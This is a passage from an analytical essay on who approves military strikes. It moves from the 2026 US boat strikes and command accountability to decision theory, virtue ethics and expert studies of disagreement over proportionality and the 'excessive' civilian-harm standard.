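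According to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat* (2026), some legal scholars said that killing the survivors would have been illegal with or without an armed conflict. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) describes a classified Justice Department opinion that treats the drugs as lawful targets because they earn money for the cartels. Turse also reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of the 11 people killed may have been victims of human trafficking.

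Later inquiries have not publicly settled what Hegseth told Bradley. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of whether the boat strikes had followed the military's six-phase targeting cycle. The evaluation will not consider whether the strikes were legal, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon watchdog to evaluate US military's boat strikes in Latin America* (2026). In late October, The Korea Times still described it as planned. In September, Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, found reasonable grounds to believe that the campaign's killings were crimes against humanity. His finding, described in Truthout's *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law*, covers 68 attacks and does not depend on who ordered this one. In November, House Republicans blocked impeachment articles against Hegseth in a 211 to 204 vote. The articles cited the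 strikes, as The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* reports.

Thompson's tests still help with the known facts. Bradley caused the second attack and knew enough to ask about its legality, so his best excuse is that he relied on legal advice. The lawyer is responsible for that advice, whatever it was. Hegseth's excuse is ignorance, but anyone who authorises a missile strike on a boat with 11 people aboard should expect that some may survive, and could decide in advance what should happen to them. If the attack was a crime that he did not order, leaving early might explain why he failed to prevent it. But command responsibility also includes a duty to act afterwards, and he endorsed the decision.

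### Records and chances to object

A chain of approvals can also make responsibility easier to trace. American targeting produces lists, folders, legal reviews and assessments, while a lone officer who decides by instinct may leave no record. POGO argues that a commander who ignored the process would probably leave a paper trail. Investigators of the Kunduz attack could establish that headquarters had received the coordinates before the gunship fired, and so identified a failure that the aircrew alone could not have explained.

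The records have to contain reasons, and someone outside the chain has to be able to read them. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said he had examined the files on about the first 46 boat strikes and found a "profound mismatch" with the assumptions in the legal opinion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. He could make that comparison only because the files existed and he could read them. The public cannot check whether he is right. If Hegseth gave a spoken order that nobody wrote down, even Kaine would have to rely on people's memories.

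Chances to object need similar conditions. The people in the room with Bradley apparently had about 45 minutes, far longer than a gunship crew usually gets. Their silence may mean that they agreed, or that nobody wanted to contradict an admiral who had just consulted his lawyer. It would be easier to tell which if each person had to give a view separately before hearing his. Objectors also need some protection. Saul criticised the government for penalising former military personnel who had urged American forces to disobey illegal orders, and a serving officer who saw that happen might reasonably keep quiet.

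## Why institutions assign decisions instead of prescribing answers

Hospitals also settle some of their hardest questions by naming who decides them. Suppose a junior surgeon works nights while a senior surgeon sleeps at home, half an hour away. When a patient arrives with stomach pain that may be appendicitis, the junior surgeon can usually decide whether to operate at once or wait until morning. If the patient is over 80 or pregnant, hospital policy requires the junior surgeon to call the senior surgeon first, but it does not specify whether the patient should have the operation.

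Lawyers and economists have offered several explanations for why institutions assign decisions instead of prescribing answers, and most would hold even if there were a correct answer that someone could write down.

### Agreeing on who decides

Harvard law professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks started from the fact that people who live together need many questions settled but disagree about the answers, though they may still be able to agree on a procedure. In their teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, Hart and Sacks argued that a decision properly reached through an established procedure should bind everyone until someone properly changes it. They called this the principle of institutional settlement.

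Suppose the patient is 85 and too confused to choose, and the two surgeons disagree about how much risk is worth taking for a few more years of life. If both accept that the senior surgeon decides, they can treat the patient tonight and keep arguing tomorrow. The junior surgeon has a reason to accept even a decision she thinks is mistaken, because a ward where everyone acted on their own view would be more dangerous.

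Hart and Sacks also asked which institutions are suited to which questions. Kennedy (2022), in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*, calls their answer a scheme of "institutional competences". They used it to explain why unelected judges may make law in a democracy. Their materials, distributed in final form in 1958, had a major influence on American legal thought until they abruptly fell from prominence in the early 1970s.

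The principle works best among people who have some reason to accept the procedure. It can explain why a colonel should respect a general's refusal to approve a strike on the post office. But it gives the residents of the apartment block much less reason to accept the general's approval, because they never had a say in the chain of command.

### Doing the work in advance or leaving it for later

A hospital could instead try to write a full rule for appendicitis. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) compare rules with other strategies for avoiding ordinary decisions or making them easier. They define a second-order decision as the choice of such a strategy before the cases arise. The other strategies include presumptions, standards, small reversible steps and delegation to someone else.

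The strategies differ in when the hard thinking happens and who does it. If the hospital writes a detailed rule, its managers do most of the thinking in advance. If it leaves the question to the senior surgeon, the managers avoid that work, but she has to think through every case herself at three in the morning. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit suggest that rational people try to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and making mistakes.

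Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit argue that rules work well when similar cases come up often, when people need to plan around the answer, or when staff are inexperienced and change frequently. They give the army as an example of high turnover. An air force that attacks hundreds of targets a month should therefore want rules, and it has many, such as the Joint Chiefs' method for drawing hazard areas. Delegation works better when a trustworthy person is available to decide and the rule-maker either lacks information or cannot produce a workable rule.

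A casualty threshold combines the two strategies. It is a rule that a duty officer can apply in seconds to tell whether a strike must go to the general, who then has to judge whether the expected deaths are excessive. Whoever wrote the orders avoided that judgment by leaving it to each later approver.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit also describe less admirable motives. Legislators may pass a vague standard because they cannot agree on a more exact one, or because they expect voters to blame the agency that fills in the details.

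### A simple model of referral

Adding the cost of deciding to the cost of mistakes gives a simple model of when to ask a superior. Suppose the junior surgeon makes the wrong decision with probability e1 and the senior surgeon with probability e2. A wrong decision costs L, and a call costs D, mostly in delay. If the junior surgeon decides alone, the expected loss is e1 × L. If she refers the case, it is e2 × L + D. She should refer when:

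(e1 − e2) × L > D

Suppose the junior surgeon is wrong 10% of the time, the senior surgeon is wrong 6% of the time, and a call causes 1 unit of harm. Calling is better when L, the harm from a wrong decision, is above 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25. For a healthy 25-year-old, who would soon recover from an unnecessary operation, L might be 10. The expected loss is 1 without a call and 1.6 with one. For a frail 82-year-old, L might be 60. The expected loss is 6 without a call and 4.6 with one, so the junior surgeon should call. The hospital uses an age limit because age is much easier to check than L.

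Calling the senior surgeon can be worthwhile even if the surgeons already have a complete rule. Suppose they all accept that they should operate if, and only if, the appendix would otherwise burst before morning. None of them can be certain whether it will, but the senior surgeon predicts this correctly more often.

A casualty threshold can arise in the same way. Suppose an army has a complete moral rule, such as that a strike must be expected to save at least twice as many civilians as it kills. Its colonels misjudge 10% of strikes and its generals 6%, because they misread intelligence or overestimate what an attack will achieve. If a referral carries a loss of 1 unit and a wrong decision a loss of 2.5 units per expected casualty, L reaches 25 at ten casualties, so the army would order colonels to refer any strike with more than ten expected casualties. That threshold comes entirely from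 the error rates and the losses, not from the moral rule. An outsider who saw only the threshold could not tell whether the army had a complete rule.

The threshold is sensitive to the figures, as these examples show for a lower level that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Higher level's error rate | Cost of referral | Refer when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 | 25 |
| 6% | 4 | 100 |
| 9% | 1 | 100 |
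| 10% | 1 | Never |
| 12% | 1 | Never |

If the higher level knows less and so makes more mistakes, referral is never justified on these grounds, and higher stakes make it worse. If the lower level errs 10% of the time and the higher level 12%, referring a case where L is 100 adds 2 units of expected loss from mistakes, plus the loss from asking. An institution would need another reason to refer the case, such as holding an elected official accountable.

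Waiting can also do more harm in important cases. If delay adds a loss of 2% of L to the fixed loss of 1 unit, the original threshold doubles to 50. At 4%, the threshold disappears because the harm from waiting cancels the benefit of better judgment. This could happen with an important target that is about to drive away.

The Pentagon could not easily have worked out its real thresholds this way, because it would have needed error rates for each level of command. By Marc Garlasco's account, it did not even compare predicted deaths with actual ones. The model also depends on people agreeing about what counts as a wrong decision. If the two surgeons disagree about how much risk an old woman should run, they will also disagree about each other's error rates.

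### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Whether a superior makes fewer mistakes depends partly on what subordinates can pass on. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, distinguish general knowledge, which is easy to transfer, from specific knowledge, which is hard to transfer. The junior surgeon can read the patient's temperature over the phone, but would find it harder to convey how the abdomen felt or how the patient's face changed over three hours. Jensen and Meckling count knowledge as transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so a longer file may not help.

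An institution can send the relevant knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or it can transfer that right to someone who already has the knowledge. Markets often do the second automatically, because whoever can make the best use of a machine will tend to pay the most for it. A colonel cannot sell his engagement authority to a captain who knows the village better, so an army has to assign it by order.

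Jensen and Meckling choose the level for a decision by weighing poor information against conflicting aims. Moving the decision down reduces mistakes from poor information, but subordinates have their own aims, and keeping those in line with the organisation's takes money and effort. The best level is the one at which moving the decision further down would add more loss from conflicting aims than it would save through better information.

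That level need not be low, because senior people have specific knowledge too. The senior surgeon may have seen many more unusual cases, or know that car crash victims are about to need the only operating room. A drone crew may know a courtyard better than anyone else, but the theatre commander may know about truce talks that a strike there would wreck.

Better communications can move decisions up to headquarters or down to local staff. Jensen and Meckling give an example of each. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to direct its shops from headquarters almost hour by hour, while the retailer J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to local managers, who chose their own stock. Similarly, a distant general can see the courtyard on live video, but the captain could also learn about the truce talks over a secure link.

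They also warn against hindsight. After a disaster it may be obvious that one easily sent message would have prevented it, but someone would have had to know beforehand which fact to send. This partly excuses the failure to pass on the analyst's note about the school site in Minab, but it is a poor excuse for the hospital strike in Kunduz, because officers keep a no-strike list so that they know in advance which coordinates matter.

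### Formal and real authority

The person with the right to decide may have little influence on the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate several projects. The superior learns which is best for her with probability E, and the subordinate learns which is best for him with probability e. If the superior is informed, she chooses. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because their interests overlap enough that his proposal is better for her, on average, than doing nothing or choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

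Suppose a general signs every strike order but independently checks only one file in ten, and his staff know enough to make a recommendation in 95% of cases. He decides 10% of the cases on his own judgment and follows the staff's recommendation in 85.5%. In the other 4.5%, nobody knows enough to propose a strike. Most of the real authority therefore lies with the people who prepare the files.

If a general signs everything the staff recommend, his error rate in the referral model (e2) equals theirs (e1), and sending him the file only adds delay. The possibility of his review might make the staff prepare files more carefully, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, close supervision makes subordinates put less work into their proposals, because a superior is more likely to overrule them. This result assumes that subordinates want their own projects to go through. A junior surgeon who is mainly afraid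 of harming the patient might behave differently.

Overload increases the staff's real authority, because a general with fifty files has less time to learn about each one. Urgency does the same, because the superior makes only a cursory check, or signs without checking if she trusts the subordinate enough. Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate might therefore submit a proposal late if the superior would dislike it, though the superior could learn to treat lateness as a warning. In dynamic targeting, most requests are late for legitimate reasons, so a general could not easily use lateness as a warning.

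Subordinates may also withhold information. Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates whose aims differ sharply from their superior's can be better off keeping her ignorant, because what they tell her could help her overrule them. An officer who badly wants a strike might therefore leave his doubts out of the file.

A general who cannot investigate still has some power. Aghion and Tirole note that if one possible outcome is bad enough, the superior can refuse to sign until the subordinate provides verifiable information that rules it out. Before the Minab strike, a commander could have demanded a recent image of the building without knowing anything about it. This works less well when the evidence is an analyst's impression that a man on a screen was behaving like a fighter.

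Counting how often superiors overrule their staff can understate their real authority, because subordinates tend not to propose what they expect a superior to refuse. This makes it hard to interpret reports that Donald Rumsfeld refused nothing in 2003. Lyndon Johnson controlled the decision on the Phuc Yen airfield even in weeks when the Joint Chiefs left it off their list.

### Telling the reasons apart

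An armed force could have at least six reasons for assigning a decision, and the orders might look the same whatever the reason. But each reason implies something different about the records or the people who decide.

| Possible reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Uncertain facts | Approvers who agree on the facts nearly always agree on the strike, and the force refers fewer cases as intelligence improves |
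| Disagreement about values | Approvers with identical facts reach different answers, and each can state a rule that gives their own |
| Cost of drafting | Written answers exist for common cases, while rare ones go to a named person |
| Secrecy | Classified orders contain answers that the public versions leave out |
| Political risk | Referrals follow likely publicity or diplomatic trouble more closely than expected deaths |
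| Uncodifiable judgment | Experienced approvers agree on cases, but nobody can write a rule that reproduces their answers |

Several of these reasons clearly apply to American practice. Political risk is one of the official criteria for a sensitive target, and parts of the 2013 rules for drone strikes are still secret. An outsider who finds only a list of approvers therefore cannot conclude that the approvers have no written answers.

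The effort of drafting a definition is a weaker explanation for leaving "excessive" undefined. The Joint Chiefs wrote a five-level method for estimating civilian harm, and there are enough strikes to justify writing a rule for weighing that harm. But such a rule may be much harder to write than the estimation method, and officials may not want to endorse one.

Disagreement about values and judgment that can't be codified are the hardest reasons to tell apart, because both can leave an institution without an agreed rule. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in a 1956 essay, which Shaw analyses in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, that discretion is a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. If Hart was right, people who approve strikes without a rule are not necessarily guessing.

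An armed force could test this by giving thirty experienced commanders the same hundred invented strike files, with all the facts fixed. Each commander would decide every case, write down a rule, and decide the cases again six months later. If each commander's rule predicted their second set of answers, but the rules differed, the main problem would be disagreement about values. If the commanders agreed on the cases but their rules failed to predict the answers, that would support the view that their judgment can't be written down as rules. If they often contradicted their own earlier answers, they might be inconsistent. Failing to write a good rule would still be weaker evidence than succeeding, because a better drafter, or a statistician working from the answers, might find one later.

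## Whether assigning authority concedes that combat ethics cannot be codified

An argument from military practice to a conclusion about ethics could run like this:

1. Armed forces have strong reasons to write rules for strikes. Staff change often, many strikes resemble one another, and officers who followed a written rule can prove it afterwards.
2. They have written many such rules, including no-strike lists and a five-level method for estimating civilian harm.
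3. For the hardest strikes, they name a person to decide instead.
4. The best explanation is that no rule captures the right answer in those cases.
5. By naming a person, an armed force therefore concedes that nobody can fully codify the ethics of combat.

The first two steps are well supported, but the third is less accurate than it looks, because a colonel judging an easier strike has no more of a formula for "excessive" than a general judging a harder one. American approval levels therefore mostly sort strikes by who judges them, rather than by whether a rule exists. If no rule gives the right answer, somebody has to judge, but it does not follow that the judge should be more senior when more people may die.

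The fourth step also relies on a claim about ethics that philosophers have long debated, mostly outside the context of air warfare.

### The case from virtue ethics

Virtue ethics starts from the character of a good person instead of from principles of right action. Its main source is Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle thought that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. Practical wisdom, in his account, is the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires. He observed that young people can be good at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it comes from experience of particular cases. He also thought it hard to define how far someone must stray from the right course before deserving blame, and he left that to perception. The word "excessive" in the law of war raises much the same difficulty.

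Aristotle applied this to law as well. A law has to be general, so eventually a case comes up that the lawmaker did not foresee, and a judge should then decide it as the lawmaker would have. He compared this to the lead strip that builders on Lesbos used to measure irregular stones, bending it to fit each one.

But Aristotle also wrote, in the *Rhetoric*, that good laws settle as much as possible in advance, because a few wise lawmakers are easier to find than many wise judges, lawmakers have time to think, and friendship or hatred may sway a judge who has the case in front of him. The same problems arise when an officer chooses a target in the middle of a battle. Someone can therefore accept Aristotle's view of rules and still want an army to write many rules.

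The best-known modern version of the argument comes from McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He began with the example of a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason, without needing a reward. McDowell described this as a sort of perceptual capacity. A kind person must also notice when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, so nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. He concluded that virtue is one complex sensitivity to what situations require.

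McDowell thought it quite implausible that anyone could turn this sensitivity into a set of rules. However subtly someone drafted the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would seem wrong even to that person, and not necessarily because they had changed their mind.

McDowell expected readers to object that people can't act consistently unless they are following some rule, even one they can't state. He answered with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Nothing the pupil wrote or said up to 1000 ruled this out. McDowell took the example to show that even the plainest rule works only among people who share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, not that we should worry about arithmetic.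 If arithmetic depends on that shared sense, we can't fault moral judgment for depending on it too.

McDowell also gave the example of someone on the way to a party who learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. Several facts about the evening could matter, but the virtuous person sees the friend's trouble as the salient one. McDowell argued that a fixed ranking of concerns could not identify the salient fact, because nobody can rank concerns in advance for every predicament.

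In the post office example, suppose the file contains a casualty estimate of eight, which is within the commander's limit, an intercepted message about ammunition, and a note that a baker on the ground floor of the apartment block has started selling bread at six each morning. The strike is planned for ten past six. On this view, an experienced commander would read the note and expect a queue in the street. A new rule about bakeries would help the next time a bakery was involved, but not with a funeral or a place where people charge their phones. A broader rule, such as "check for anything that draws a crowd", would work only if the person applying it could recognise such things.

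The 2017 strike on al-Jadida may be a real example, because an approver with the right kind of attention might have guessed that families were sheltering in the house.

Another part of McDowell's account fits proportionality less well. He held that a courageous person does not weigh danger against the reasons for standing firm, because in that situation the danger stops counting as a reason to leave. This is a fairly good description of an officer who would never consider killing helpless shipwrecked sailors, whatever the military advantage. But the law of proportionality requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and the residents' deaths remain a reason against bombing the post office even if the bombing is justified.

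Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), defined a right action as what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Critics had complained that this gives no guidance. She replied that every virtue supplies an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". These are rules, but a person who doesn't understand cruelty can't follow the rule against it, and more rules of the same kind won't supply the understanding.

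Hursthouse also accepted that in some dilemmas two virtuous people could act differently and both act well. If she was right, one good commander might bomb the post office and another might refuse, without either lacking practical wisdom. A rule requiring the same answer from both would then be mistaken.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used the idea against autonomous weapons in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) sets out their argument in two premises: a machine can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment can be codified, and it cannot be. The second premise also applies to human commanders. To support it, Purves and his colleagues cited McDowell and Jonathan Dancy, who denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. They also cited philosophers who accept principles but think that applying them takes sensitivity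 and imagination.

Including these philosophers makes the premise easier to accept and less damaging to the idea of a code. An army could have a complete and correct set of moral rules and still need good officers to apply them. Philosophical Disquisitions calls the stronger claim, that no such rules exist, plausible but doubts that anyone could prove it firmly enough to settle policy.

### What defenders of principles reply

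Brad Hooker, one of the philosophers Purves and his colleagues cited, defends rule-consequentialism. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argued that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone absorbed it, taking into account the effort of teaching it. Complicated codes are hard to teach and easy to misapply, so the best code is fairly simple.

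Hooker accepts that it can take judgment to tell whether a rule applies. He therefore agrees with McDowell that ethics cannot be codified, if codifying it means writing rules that someone without good judgment could apply correctly. They disagree about whether correct principles exist at all.

Hooker's theory also suggests that an approval ladder could be part of a moral code rather than evidence that the code is incomplete. The best code for an air force might include the rule "refer any strike with more than ten expected casualties to a general", because tired officers would follow it more reliably than a more exact moral formula.

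Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that belief in practical wisdom is a reason to look for principles. A wise person can tell, in new situations, which facts matter and which cancel others out. McKeever and Ridge thought this ability would be hard to understand unless the relevant facts were limited enough for a human mind to grasp, so they thought we should try to state them.

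Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a related argument in 2000 about how people learn moral words. A child hears "cruel" applied to a limited number of acts and then applies it correctly to new ones. This would be a mystery unless cruel acts had a pattern in common, which somebody could in principle describe.

McDowell had partly answered this in advance. He wrote that a pupil who works out a universal formula from a few examples is no less remarkable than one whose sensitivity the examples have trained. That seems fair as an account of learning, but there could still be a pattern that nobody consciously knows. Linguists can describe rules of grammar that native speakers follow without being able to state them, and someone might do the same for experienced commanders.

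W. D. Ross took a middle position in *The Right and the Good* (1930), arguing that there are several basic duties, each of which always counts, but no fixed ranking among them. The law of proportionality has a similar structure. Additional Protocol I specifies which harms count against an attack and what kind of advantage counts for it, so a commander may not count revenge or favorable publicity as an advantage. The protocol therefore codifies which considerations matter but leaves their weights to the person deciding.

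*Virtues and Rules in War*, an article in military ethics, describes some scholars' view that drones and similar technologies should move the ethics of war from virtues towards rules, because courage and mercy matter less when one side takes no risk. This is more convincing about the crew than about the approver, because a general in an operations centre never needed much physical courage to sign an order. The approver needs attention to deal with something like the bakery note.

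### Whether approvers can become experts

If practical wisdom comes from experience, approving strikes has to be the kind of experience people can learn from. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile two lines of research that many people saw as opposed. Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition, and Klein for studying its successes in people such as fire commanders. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. An expert's feeling of confidence is not good evidence that either condition is met.

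A fire commander who expects a floor to collapse finds out within minutes whether it does. Someone who approves strikes has at least three things to learn, and the conditions for learning differ for each.

The physical effects of weapons are fairly regular. Engineers can test a bomb against a wall, and aircraft can photograph the damage.

The number of people in a building is much less regular, because war changes where people live and sleep. Feedback about civilian deaths is also poor, because military investigators rarely visit the site of a strike. Suppose a general approves 100 strikes, ten of which kill civilians nobody expected to be there, but he learns about only two of them. Judging from experience, he will put his error rate at 2% when it is actually 10%, and more practice will only make him more confident in the wrong figure.

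It is even harder to learn whether the deaths were excessive, because nothing that happens later will show the answer. A commander can find out that nine people died and that the brigade lost contact with its units for six hours, but can't check whether nine deaths were too many.

Other people's reactions give some guidance, but they can mislead. Broude and Levy (2019) point out in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that the law requires investigators to consider only the information available at the time of the decision. If a bad result influences investigators anyway, commanders will learn which strikes turned out badly rather than which ones they should have refused. Intuition can mislead too. In *The Problem with Proportionality in War*, Quist quotes the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who warn that gut instinct and emotion can cut short a commander's deliberation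 and are open to strong biases.

The most senior officials get the least practice at approving strikes. Peter Gersten ran strikes against Islamic State from an operations floor, whereas a defence secretary may see only the exceptional cases, between many other duties. If approving strikes does teach practical wisdom, American procedure takes the most sensitive strikes away from the people with the most practice.

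Experienced commanders may still have learned something. They discuss cases with colleagues and lawyers, and McDowell thinks everyone learns to judge through that kind of shared training. But the training should lead them to some agreement.

### How far experts agree

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, reported an experiment on this with 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American laypeople.

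Each participant read about attacks on two targets, an enemy's main headquarters and a relatively small air base. The researchers told participants that a less harmful attack would not bring the same advantage. Participants who accepted that a target was legitimate could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians died, give a maximum number of civilian deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer.

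To test for bias, the researchers varied details that should not matter. They changed the order of the two targets, described the attack as past or future, and first asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to see whether their own answers would shift towards 30.

The academics and officers passed two tests of basic understanding. They mostly gave a number, while the laypeople split fairly evenly between a number and the two extreme answers. They also allowed more deaths, on average, for the headquarters than for the air base, as the principle of proportionality would suggest. But the numbers themselves were far apart:

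| Maximum civilian deaths | Academics | Officers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

These figures cover only the people who gave a number. A few gave very large numbers, so the officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448 although their median was 50.

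At least half of these officers would have forbidden the attack on the headquarters if it would kill 100 civilians, and at least a quarter would have allowed it even if it killed 200. The academics disagreed more widely about the headquarters than the laypeople did.

Statman and colleagues looked for explanations within the groups. Lawyers, philosophers and other academics did not differ much from one another. Officers with combat experience also did not differ much from those without it, which counts against the idea that war trains a commander's moral perception. Nationality mattered more. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers, and that Americans and non-Americans differed in how much they agreed among themselves.

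In the same article, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the difficulty as a missing coefficient. If V is the military value of a target, the largest acceptable number of civilian deaths would be:

N = k × V

"Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said of k. His formula also shows a weakness in the experiment, because a spread of answers could come from different military estimates, different moral weights or both. Suppose two officers agree on the moral weight, setting k at 5, but one thinks the headquarters is worth 10 units of military value and the other 40. The first would accept 50 deaths and the second 200, although they disagree only about the headquarters' military value.

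A defender of McDowell could also object that asking for a maximum number is asking for a rule, and that a commander who judges particular strikes well may be no better than anyone else at naming a maximum. The participants who first judged an attack with 30 deaths had a more realistic task, but they had only a written description, whereas a real approver can ask questions.

Each participant also judged only two targets, which is too few to show whether each was following a stable rule of their own. If they were, that would be evidence that they disagreed about values, not that their judgment could not be codified.

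An earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also supported the idea that experts understand the principle, because its 331 legal experts changed their judgments about targeted killings in response to relevant facts. The larger experiment appeared in English as *Unreliable Protection* (2020), which concludes that the disagreement casts doubt on how reliably proportionality protects civilians, even when both sides try to respect it.

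*In Bello Proportionality* (2022), the researchers' follow-up, examines the philosophical implications of the experiment without repeating it, and suggests viewing proportionality through virtue ethics. This makes some sense if the aim is for commanders to care about civilians and look hard for ways to spare them, but less if the aim is to find out what is proportionate. Hursthouse allowed that good people may differ over a dilemma, but the academics' answers spanned a tenfold range, so their shared perception can have settled very little.

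Amichai Cohen argued in the Israel Democracy Institute's article that, since experts can't agree on a number, the law should focus on what a force does before deciding to attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards. An army could accept that advice without taking a view on whether a correct number exists.

### The reasonable military commander

When no one has reduced a judgment to a rule, lawyers can ask how a reasonable person would make it. A committee took this approach in a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which reviewed NATO's bombing during the Kosovo war and recommended against opening an investigation. The committee thought extreme cases were easy. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it need not spare an ammunition dump just because a farmer is ploughing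 nearby. For the cases in between, the committee proposed weighing military advantage against harm to civilians as a "reasonable military commander" would.

The reasonable commander resembles Aristotle's person of practical wisdom but doesn't have to find the single right answer. The commander's decision only has to fall within the range that other reasonable commanders would accept, just as two careful drivers might choose different speeds on a wet road. Courts apply this kind of standard to many ordinary activities because they need a way to judge cases that no legislator spelled out. They do so without assuming that driving, for example, cannot be codified at all.

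The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage and civilian lives differently, and that commanders from different countries would not always agree in close cases. Statman's results support the second prediction but complicate the first. The academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers', although many readers would expect the lawyer to be stricter.

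A wide spread also weakens the standard. If a court treated the middle half of the officers' answers as reasonable, it could not condemn an attack on the headquarters that was expected to cause 150 deaths, or criticise a commander who refused to accept 31. The committee thought that in many cases reasonable commanders would still agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. That may be true, but it means the standard works best in clear cases, where an approver needs little help.

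### Practical wisdom or political risk

Even if some moral judgments cannot be codified, that may not be why armies require higher-level approval for certain strikes. An army seeking practical wisdom would try to send hard cases to wise people who know the facts, while one concerned about political risk would send embarrassing cases to the officials who would have to answer for them.

| | Expected if practical wisdom is the reason | Expected if political risk is the reason | American practice |
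|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of approver | Selection for judgment | Selection by political office | Promotion for generals; appointment or election for the defence secretary and president |
| Distance from the facts | Close to the target, or in touch with people who are | Close to other political decisions | Washington for sensitive targets |
| Triggers for referral | Closely balanced cases | Likely publicity or diplomatic trouble | Civilian harm, environmental harm, and political or public reaction |
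| Records | Reasoned decisions that later approvers can study | Little need for moral reasons | Folders and legal reviews, mostly secret |

Some of the triggers are openly political, so a strike that endangers nobody can still need Washington's approval. Practical wisdom about civilian lives can't explain that requirement.

Political risk doesn't fully explain why some strikes need higher approval either. Deaths in a remote valley may attract no publicity, but a high estimate of civilian deaths would still send the strike to a higher authority. Environmental harm is also a moral concern in its own right. But civilian deaths and poisoned water can embarrass a government, so the same trigger often fits both the political and the moral explanation.

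The strongest evidence against the practical-wisdom explanation is that the criteria follow the size of the possible harm more closely than the difficulty of the judgment. A strike expected to kill 40 people to destroy one truck is easy to judge, because almost any decent officer would refuse it, yet it would have needed higher approval under the old casualty cut-off. A strike expected to kill three people and delay a small attack by an hour could be much harder to judge, but would have stayed with the local commander. Sorting strikes by size makes sense for an army worried about serious mistakes or headlines, and the simple model of referral also predicts it. An army that wanted wise people to settle close moral questions would instead sort strikes by how closely the considerations balance.

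The doctrine leaves some room for the second approach, because since 2018 a casualty estimate alone has not determined whether a strike needs approval from a higher authority. A commander who finds a small case unusually hard can still refer it upward. But public doctrine has no test for moral difficulty comparable to its list of political and physical consequences.

Practical wisdom explains who holds authority better at the military levels than at the civilian ones. A general has usually spent decades in uniform, and promotion boards presumably pay some attention to judgment. But the Pentagon's stated reasons for reserving strikes to senior commanders concern the advantages of their position, which a newly promoted general has from the first day. The explanation is weakest for the president, who needs no experience of approving strikes to take office.

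The evidence from records is less clear, because no collection of strike decisions and the reasons for them is public. Such a collection would let approvers see how their predecessors had handled, for example, a command post beside an apartment block, much as judges read earlier cases. One may exist in classified files or in the memory of lawyers who advised on hundreds of strikes, but each new approver would then depend on someone passing it on.

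### Three conclusions about the missing rule

Someone who finds no rule for "excessive" could conclude that combat ethics cannot be codified, that it can be but nobody has managed it yet, or that writing the rule down would be unwise. These conclusions are easy to confuse because all three leave the decision to a person. But in the first case an army should train and select approvers, in the second it should keep trying to write the rule, and in the third it might write a rule and keep it secret, or decide not to write one.

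McDowell gives the best philosophical case that ethics cannot be codified, but his argument is about moral life in general. If it is right, it applies to a corporal's decision to search a house as much as to a president's decision to bomb one, so it can't explain why an army handles the two decisions so differently.

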